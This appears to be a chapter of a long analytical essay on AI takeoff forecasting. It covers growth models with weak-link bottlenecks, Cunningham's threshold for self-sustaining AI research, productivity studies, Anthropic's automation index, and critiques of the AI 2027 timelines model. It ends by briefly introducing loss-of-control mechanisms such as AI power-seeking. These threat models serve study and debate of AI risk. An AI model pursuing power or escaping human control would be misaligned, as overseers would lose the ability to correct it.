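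$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $s$ is those tasks' share of the economy's costs and $\sigma$ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

If AI took over cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with $\sigma$ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Output would rise by half at 0.5, more than triple at 0.75, and be infinite at 1. Assuming for convenience that $\sigma$ is 1 therefore removes the limit that weak links place on output.

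Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up the search for new ideas, which in turn lead to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate they have in American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income stays finite if people must always do some of the tasks. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which is half a per cent a year in the model.

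Growth accelerates for decades in all of these versions, so weak links delay the acceleration but don't prevent it. In the version that follows past business trends, nobody could tell from growth figures for about 75 years whether the economy was on the path with a permanent human share or the one without.

The numbers are less certain than the pattern. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halved ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improve than workers in American business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their projections depend on this gap between machines and workers. Their equation for new ideas also has the same form as Jones's 1995 equation and treats time as continuous, so Ord's doubts about infinite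 growth apply here too.

Economists disagree about how many weak links automation must remove before growth can accelerate much. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, holds that it must remove the vast majority. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this line of work with a model by Davidson and three co-authors, in which infinite growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Both sides accept that bottlenecks matter, so they need evidence about how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Jones adds that weak links may bring some harms forward while delaying the benefits, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. A malicious user might therefore need an AI that is superhuman only at hacking.

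### World3

The best-known dispute over whether a model's conclusion survives new assumptions concerns World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, linked population, industry, farming, pollution and natural resources in feedback loops, many with long delays. They claimed to have found the system's behaviour modes (the general shape of its path, such as a smooth levelling-off or a rise followed by a collapse), but did not claim to predict exact values for particular years.

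In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, growth continues into the twenty-first century and then collapses as resources run short. Doubling the resources leads to a collapse caused by pollution instead. Even after also adding cleaner industry, higher farm yields and better birth control, the collapse still comes before 2100. *The Limits to Growth* concludes that the system normally overshoots and collapses unless people deliberately limit growth.

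In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex objected to the form of these tests. World3 let population and industry grow exponentially, but its technological remedies were mostly one-off gains, which exponential growth always overtakes eventually. When the Sussex group let technology improve the supply of resources and the control of pollution by a small percentage every year, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The MIT team thought it unrealistic to expect such improvement to continue without cost or delay. More runs of the model could not settle this disagreement about technology. The original tests had varied the size of the remedies but not their form, much as a takeoff modeller might try many values of $r$ without questioning the power law.

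In 2008 Graham Turner compared the runs with thirty years of data and found that the standard run fitted better than the two alternatives he considered. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that two other runs fitted best, one with doubled resources that ends in collapse and one with very rapid technological progress that ends in a milder decline. These two runs had barely diverged by 2020, so Herrington could not tell from the data which of them the world was following.

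## Can the parts of a takeoff model be tested when the whole cannot?

When data on the whole system can't settle which run of a model is right, as with World3, a modeller can measure the relationships inside the model instead. If a takeoff model is a chain of quantities that can be measured today, the modeller may find a wrong link without waiting for a takeoff.

Cunningham and colleagues do this with their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, $s + pq > 1$. There $s$ was the strength of the direct loop between algorithms, $p$ the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and $q$ the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. They now assume that AI speeds up improvement only by adding to research effort, a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI researchers and chips for experiments. That splits $q$ into $a \times b$, where $b$ is the effect of capability on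 research effort and $a$ is the effect of research effort on improvement. If we subtract $s$ from both sides and divide by $1-s$, we get

$$\underbrace{\frac{a}{1-s}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{b}_{\text{capability to effort}} \times \underbrace{p}_{\text{efficiency to capability}} > 1$$

### The threshold of 15 per cent

When algorithms improve at a steady rate, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 study, which estimated that efficiency tripled each year, so that developers needed a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. Research effort (staff and computing power for experiments) has also roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1.

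For the third factor they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also treat the index as the logarithm of capability, which makes the third factor 6.5. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

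Over a year, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, seven points nearly triple it. AI would then supply about as much extra effort as companies now get by tripling their staff and chips, so algorithms would keep improving at about the same rate even if companies stopped adding either. Above that threshold, algorithms would improve faster and faster.

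The value of exactly 1 for the return to research is uncertain. A more recent estimate is that efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole training process, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort grew tenfold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 32 per cent.

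We can check such alternatives against the other factors. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and the third factor were 6.5, better algorithms would add 15 points a year. Training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, would add about ten more, for a total of about 25. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores only 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released over a year earlier. Threefold growth in efficiency fits that gain much better, so a threshold as low as 7 per cent looks unlikely unless the third factor is also wrong. The third factor may be wrong, because Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithms mostly helped large-scale training. If so, the effect of computing power is a poor guide to the effect of better algorithms.

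### The rough estimate of 9 per cent

Nobody has measured the second factor directly, but Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from two index scores and a survey. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If we spread a fourfold gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9 per cent, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4.

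They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess that AI's help is worth about as much as having the staff work 1.55 times as fast. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the large AI companies. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. We can convert each of these figures in the same way:

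| Estimate | Gain from AI | Implied gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, self-reported | 4 times | 9% |
| METR survey, speed | 3 times | 7% |
| METR survey, value | 1.4 to 2 times | 2 to 4% |
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 times | 3% |

All of these are well below 15 per cent, which would require a more than ninefold gain over the 16 points. They also probably overstate the gain in research effort, because staff are only one input to it.

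The averages could still hide a steep recent rise. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as productive after the first 11 points and four times as productive after all 16. The average gain per point would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last five points would have added about 22 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the second factor without asking for opinions. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers equals the percentage increase in research effort it would get from having 1 per cent more of them. We then multiply this share by a conversion rate between better AI and more AI, which older studies imply is between 0.15 and 0.3. A company would reach the threshold at the higher rate if it spent just over half of its research budget on running AI researchers, but at the lower rate even the whole budget would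 fall slightly short. The actual share is probably still small, though no company has published it. The conversion rate is also doubtful, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The second factor could shrink as AI improves if research ran short of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour and computing power can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Growth could then become explosive only if each improvement made the next so much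 easier that human researchers alone could have started the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. The elasticity is above 1 if companies respond by more than doubling their computing power per employee, and below 1 if they increase it by less. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

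They did the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and chips could easily replace each other. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

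A made-up example shows how one history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per employee. Its use of computing has risen by more than the price has fallen, which gives an elasticity of 2. But suppose its largest models have also become 100 times bigger, so that each large experiment needs 100 times as much computing. The company then runs the same number of large experiments per employee as before, even though each costs ten times as much relative to wages, which gives an elasticity of zero.

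We can't determine from the data which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that, in the second calculation, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development compute went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticities, but a change in the ratio over the years could.

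The first answer also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their robustness checks as similar, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated that price differently. The new estimate is below 1, though it isn't precise enough to rule out a value slightly above 1.

### Developers with and without AI

The estimate of 9 per cent depends on people knowing how much AI helps them, and a controlled trial suggests they may not. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per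 cent.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

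METR (2026) thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to do half of their work without it, so this kind of trial may fail just as the second factor rises.

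METR's survey avoids that problem but brings back the problem of self-assessment. METR asked about value as well as speed because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though her project hardly needs one. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value by two or more of METR's measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

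Writing software is also only part of AI research. According to Anthropic figures reported by Nolan (2026), Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code the company adopts, and engineers there ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they used to. But people still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the bottleneck.

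### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI devised and which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

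The share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

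Anthropic therefore relied on its own model to rate that model's importance. Even accurate ratings would not give the second factor, because the share of tasks that AI leads doesn't measure speed. A task that Claude leads may take as long as before, and a few tasks that it can't lead may delay all the others. Still, the change is so large that it is hard to believe nothing happened between February and August.

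In the same month, Anthropic reported that its pace of progress had shown no sustained doubling. That is compatible with METR's later estimate of a rough doubling, which had a wide range and covered only well-defined tasks. The share of work that Claude led, as measured by the index, grew at least 26-fold in six months, while the pace of progress may not have doubled.

### Sixty years without an explosion

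El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that as of November 2025, sixty years after Good's argument, nobody had observed an AI system improving itself in a sustained way, and that people had devised every major architectural advance of the previous three years. He concluded that the long absence of sustained self-improvement should make us think a near-term catastrophe from superintelligence is less likely.

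Most of those sixty years provide little evidence about Good's claim, which was about what would happen once machines could design better machines. For most of that time, no machine could. The lack of an ultraintelligent machine is some evidence that the first one is hard to build, but it doesn't test what would happen after one was built.

El Louadi also argues from recent data that AI performance has improved smoothly as computing power has grown, with no sudden bend that would suggest self-improvement. But Cunningham and colleagues assume the same smooth relationship in their third factor. In their model, an acceleration would come from researchers finding better algorithms faster, which doesn't require a bend in that relationship.

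His other evidence is that spending on AI research and development rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Gains on MMLU have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, so the rising spending is better evidence. It agrees with the estimate that companies have had to triple their research effort every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate.

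Evidence from 2026 weakens El Louadi's claim that people control every step of the process. In one Anthropic assessment, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. The feedback that Good described now seems to exist, but El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed it sustaining its own acceleration. Anthropic found no work at level 5, and the estimates of what each index point adds are all below 15 per cent.

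### From the parts back to the whole

Even perfect measurements would describe only current AI research, and researchers might take them during a growth spurt. The formula behind the first factor also holds only while algorithms improve at a steady rate, so it would become unreliable as soon as progress began to accelerate.

All three measurements could also be right while their product was wrong. Suppose some improvements make existing models cheaper to run, and others make new models more capable. If AI mostly helps with the first kind, a study of research effort might find a gain of 20 per cent per index point. A study of past models might correctly find a third factor of 6.5, because people had made many improvements of the second kind. With a return to research of 1, the product would be 1.3, but progress in capability would not sustain its own acceleration, because AI would mostly be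 speeding up improvements that don't make it more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check the results easily, which makes such a mismatch plausible.

A modeller could test the combination as well as the parts by using this year's measurements to predict next year's growth in algorithmic efficiency. She would need several years of consistent data from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by those companies, and warns that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular measures that would fill some of the gaps, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.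 Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. That would help with Anthropic's figures, but a modeller would need the same figures from its competitors to know whether Anthropic's are typical.

Companies could also run experiments that outsiders can't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make if they had twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If they expected little from doubling either alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would be some evidence that AI researchers could not make up for a shortage of chips.

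## What did close examination of the AI 2027 timelines model show?

Outsiders checked the code of the timelines model behind AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, for mistakes and asked whether its makers had good reasons for choosing one curve over another. They could do so because the group had published the code and offered to pay for useful criticism. Measuring the parts of a model can't uncover either kind of problem.

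In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as a system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5 per cent of its computing power. The system doesn't have to decide what to research. In the AI 2027 scenario, it arrives in March 2027.

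They used two methods and ran each many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges they thought plausible. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own inputs for the second method. The median dates were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | none given |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, including factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

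The ranges around these dates were wide. Lifland's 80 per cent range for the second method ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

### Infinity after 45 months

The first method extrapolates METR's time horizon, measured at 80 per cent success instead of 50. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six working weeks. Lifland thought about six months would be enough if METR's tasks were like real work, but because they aren't, he set the threshold at ten working years.

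The AI 2027 timelines model used 4.5 months for the first doubling. This was a compromise between METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019 and a faster rate since 2024 that was based on few data points. Lifland then gave a 45 per cent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45 per cent chance that it would shrink and a 10 per cent chance that it would grow. If it shrank, each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

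Let $T_0$ be the length of the first doubling and $\alpha$ the fraction by which each later one is shorter. Then $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

As $n$ grows, the last term approaches zero and the total approaches $T_0/\alpha$. With $T_0$ at 4.5 months and $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

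| 80% horizon reached | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, each doubling 10% shorter | Months, constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 6 working weeks (Jurkovic's threshold) | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 10 working years (Lifland's threshold) | 16.3 | 37 | 73 |
| 134,000 working years | 30 | 43 | 135 |

The accelerating curve for the horizon $H$ is the power law $\dot{H} = kH^r$, with $r$ at about 1.15. Ord's equation for a takeoff has the same form, but there the acceleration comes from AI doing research. Here it is supposed to come from the tasks, on the theory that a system that can do a month's work has most of the skills it needs to do two months' work. Lifland and Jurkovic then added the effect of AI on research separately, so their "exponential" case also speeds up, and their accelerating case speeds up for both reasons.

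The AI 2027 timelines model adds about four months to its forecast to allow for making the system fast and cheap enough. It subtracts about one month because companies may have better models internally than they have released.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The most thorough criticism came in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. titotal pointed out that the starting horizon doesn't appear in $T_0/\alpha$, so the curve becomes infinite on the same date wherever it begins. A Reddit user had already run the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

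Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. With the central values, an AI system that started at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and then less than one more month to reach ten working years.

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the test changes one input when it should change two. In their theory, the difficulty of a doubling depends on the horizon already reached, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the system would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

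This seems a good answer to the test, but it doesn't support setting $\alpha$ at 10 per cent. The curve becomes infinite after 90 months if $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, and after 30 months if it is 15 per cent. The April version used 10 per cent in every accelerating run and gave no argument for that value. Lifland corrected this fault in the parameter in a May update by giving $\alpha$ a range, which moved the median by only a month. The fixed starting horizon was a similar fault, although the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo's group) doubts that correcting it would matter much.

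Using a curve that must become infinite is a structural choice. Lifland and Kokotajlo defend it by arguing that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so if such a system is possible, the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential. They also argue that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks require scattered pieces of specialist knowledge. But titotal doubts that doubling the horizon gets easier for today's AI as tasks get longer, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks to train on than of long ones.

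Even if the first argument is right, it applies only to the end of the curve. The horizon could double at a steady rate for years before turning upwards shortly before the end. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that this is conceivable, though they expect an earlier turn. Lifland also estimated how much easier doublings become at different horizon lengths, without first working out what his estimates implied for the curve. They made each doubling about 7 per cent easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30 per cent easier between weeks and years. No single percentage fits both ranges, and he concluded that the curve was too steep at short horizons relative to long ones.

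### Running the model backwards

The next fault was in how the code represents help from AI. It multiplies the speed of research by a factor that, in Lifland's version, rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. To test the formula, titotal ran it backwards with Jurkovic's inputs and got a factor of around 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. The result also implied that research had sped up by well over half since 2022, whereas Jurkovic had guessed that the benefit of AI was between 3 and 30 per cent.

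Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain from AI (the factor minus one), but the code interpolated the factor itself. If $x$ is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the two versions are

$$\text{as coded: } 1.1\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x} \qquad\qquad \text{as intended: } 1 + 0.1\left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}$$

Halfway between the present and a superhuman coder, the code multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The intended formula never gives a factor below one, even when run far into the past. Correcting the error moved the median forecast of the time-horizon method about nine months later.

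After the correction, the accelerating curve also matched METR's past measurements much better, while the exponential curve matched the earliest ones worse. The AI Futures Project attributed the good match largely to luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication. It added that doing so would have exposed the bug. A hindcast can therefore be useful even when it would do little to validate a model. The corrected factor for AI's help also roughly agreed with past values, but these were estimates by six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, because nobody had measured them.

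### Two curves through eleven points

Next, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, which had only 11 points. One was the accelerating curve with its inputs adjusted to fit the data. Its first doubling took 4.6 months, and each later doubling took 8.4 per cent less time than the one before. The other was a gentler curve that titotal called "quadexp". Each had three adjustable numbers. They fitted the data almost equally well, and both fitted better than the curves Lifland and Jurkovic had used. By 2030, the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

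This is a clear case of structural uncertainty, because the data are the same and only the equation differs. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them. One reaches both forecasters' thresholds in mid-2026. Another, METR's long-run trend, reaches Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A third levels off at about ten hours and never reaches either. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique. If the data can't show which curve is right, the 45 per cent that Lifland gave to the accelerating one has to come from his arguments about long tasks, and his confidence in those arguments was a matter of judgement.

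### The benchmark that never entered the simulation

Lifland preferred the second method, which depends less on the shape of the curve. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, and asks when AI will score 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve. It then estimates how long AI will take to progress from there to month-long coding projects, and adds further gaps between those projects and real work at an AI company. The central estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, were:

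| Gap to cross | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Excluding the first row, FutureSearch's gaps total about 62 months and Lifland's about 25. Nobody could check these numbers against data when the forecasters chose them, because the systems involved didn't yet exist.

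The method started with a forecast of RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and found that AI would reach 1.5 during 2026. They had to assume where the curve would level off, and chose a score of about 2. They reported that changing this ceiling made little difference, but titotal noticed that they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data too, the best fit had AI scores already close to their maximum. That result isn't believable either, because the scores hadn't clearly begun to level off.

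Then titotal read the code and found no RE-Bench calculation in it. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said that the fitted curve had informed these judgements. The write-up included both ranges, and titotal withdrew an earlier claim that it had left them out. Forecasters can reasonably adjust a fitted curve by judgement. The fault was mainly in the presentation, because a reader who saw a curve fitted to data could easily assume that the simulation used it.

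A graph on the AI 2027 website had a similar problem. It showed a curve rising through past time horizons towards 2027, but the curve didn't come from the timelines model. According to the caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, whereas the model used 10 per cent. The group later discovered that, because of a bug, the curve didn't match the caption either. By then, Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had shared versions of the graph that included new METR results as support for their prediction, although Kokotajlo had cautioned that it was too early to tell.

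### What the group conceded and defended

The group paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic. Johnson's suggestions had the larger effect. They led to the May update, which moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. The biggest change, which added 13 months, was to account better for research getting harder as it advances. With the interpolation bug also fixed, the median became November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

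The AI Futures Project also dropped one argument for the accelerating curve and accepted that it had joined the pieces of the second method badly. It kept the curve, which Lifland now thought deserved a weight of more than 45 per cent.

Lifland had defended the model in June as the "least bad" one available. He and Kokotajlo argued that publishing it let readers see where their dates came from and let critics improve on it. The corrections support this, because critics could not have checked an intuition for errors like the interpolation bug. But readers can't follow the reasoning if the graphs don't match the simulation. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Titotal objected mainly to people basing life decisions on such a model, which is a separate dispute.

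### Five years later, then earlier again

That same month the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It covers the automation of coding, then of research taste (judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them), and finally AI that improves itself without human researchers. With Lifland's central inputs, the model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with a constant doubling time, so the new date is three to five years later.

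The group attributed about two years of the five-year difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. This lower estimate came partly from correcting the interpolation and partly from accounting for diminishing returns. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, and another from expecting companies to add staff and chips more slowly. The last year came from new parameter values, and only about 0.6 of that year reflected slower progress on the 80 per cent horizon than the group had expected. Most of the revision therefore came from reconsidering the model and its assumptions rather than from new evidence about AI progress.

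The new model kept the accelerating curve, with each doubling about 8 per cent easier than the last. When Kokotajlo replaced this curve with a plain exponential and kept his other inputs the same, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. All of the group's revisions together had changed the forecast by as much.

Newspapers reported the change as a retreat. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026 the AI Futures Project responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which said the coverage contained substantial errors. The scenario's title had made such errors likely. The scenario's first footnote, quoted in a discussion of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, described the story as "something like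 our mode", meaning the single most likely date. The medians were later because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, so counting from 2027 exaggerates how far either of them moved.

The forecasts soon moved back to earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. These dates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because an automated coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder, which must be 30 times as fast as people.

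### Would a matching trend confirm the curve?

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the predictions that AI 2027 had made for 2025. According to the website Apolo, they found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions had come true. The scenario allowed 23 months from its publication to the superhuman coder. At 65 per cent of the pace, this would take 35 months and put the coder in early 2028, if the shortfall stayed constant. The later stages could slip by more, because Kokotajlo and Lifland also found that AI had helped with research less than the scenario assumed. The scenario was set near the group's most likely date, but their median dates were later and implied roughly this slower pace.

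Evidence from later in 2026 looks more favourable to the model. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, close to the 4.5 that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen. This supports their decision to give the faster recent trend more weight than METR's seven-month doubling time, but it doesn't show whether the doubling time is shrinking.

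To see why, we can leave out AI's effect on research and compare the two curves in May 2026, 14 months after their starting point. The horizon would have doubled about every 4.0 months on average and reached 2.9 hours if doubling times shrink, or doubled every 4.5 months and reached 2.2 hours if they stay constant. The Institute's figure of 4.2 months falls between the two rates, and METR's measurements are far too uncertain to tell 2.9 hours from 2.2. By March 2027, 24 months after the start, the two curves would give about 38 hours and 10 hours. By March 2028, they would give five working years and 64 hours, which would be easy to tell apart, but on the faster curve Lifland's threshold would then be only a month away.

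Even if the doublings were clearly getting shorter, the cause might not be the one in the model. In December 2025, Kokotajlo himself leaned towards another explanation, which was that AI companies had begun in 2024 to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its successes. That could speed up progress until reinforcement learning took up most of the available computing power and could no longer grow so fast. He noted that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where there was no reason to expect a curve that becomes infinite. A third possible cause is AI's growing help with research.

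These explanations have different implications for effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If long tasks require the same skills, each doubling of the horizon should need a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. If AI is speeding up research, effective compute should grow faster, but each doubling could need the same increase as before. A modeller could therefore learn more by plotting the horizon against effective compute than against the date. This would require a good estimate of how fast algorithms are improving, and current estimates vary widely.

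She would also need METR to keep measuring. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, and that nobody would then be able to tell a steady exponential from a curve about to become infinite. He would have preferred to extrapolate from regular studies of how much AI speeds up coding, but the data didn't exist.

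## What do models of loss of control explain?

Even if we knew exactly when a superhuman coder would arrive, we might still not know whether people could control it. Models of loss of control mostly describe one of three mechanisms. AI systems might seek power because it helps with almost any goal, developers might neglect safety to beat their rivals, or people might gradually lose the roles through which they influence society.

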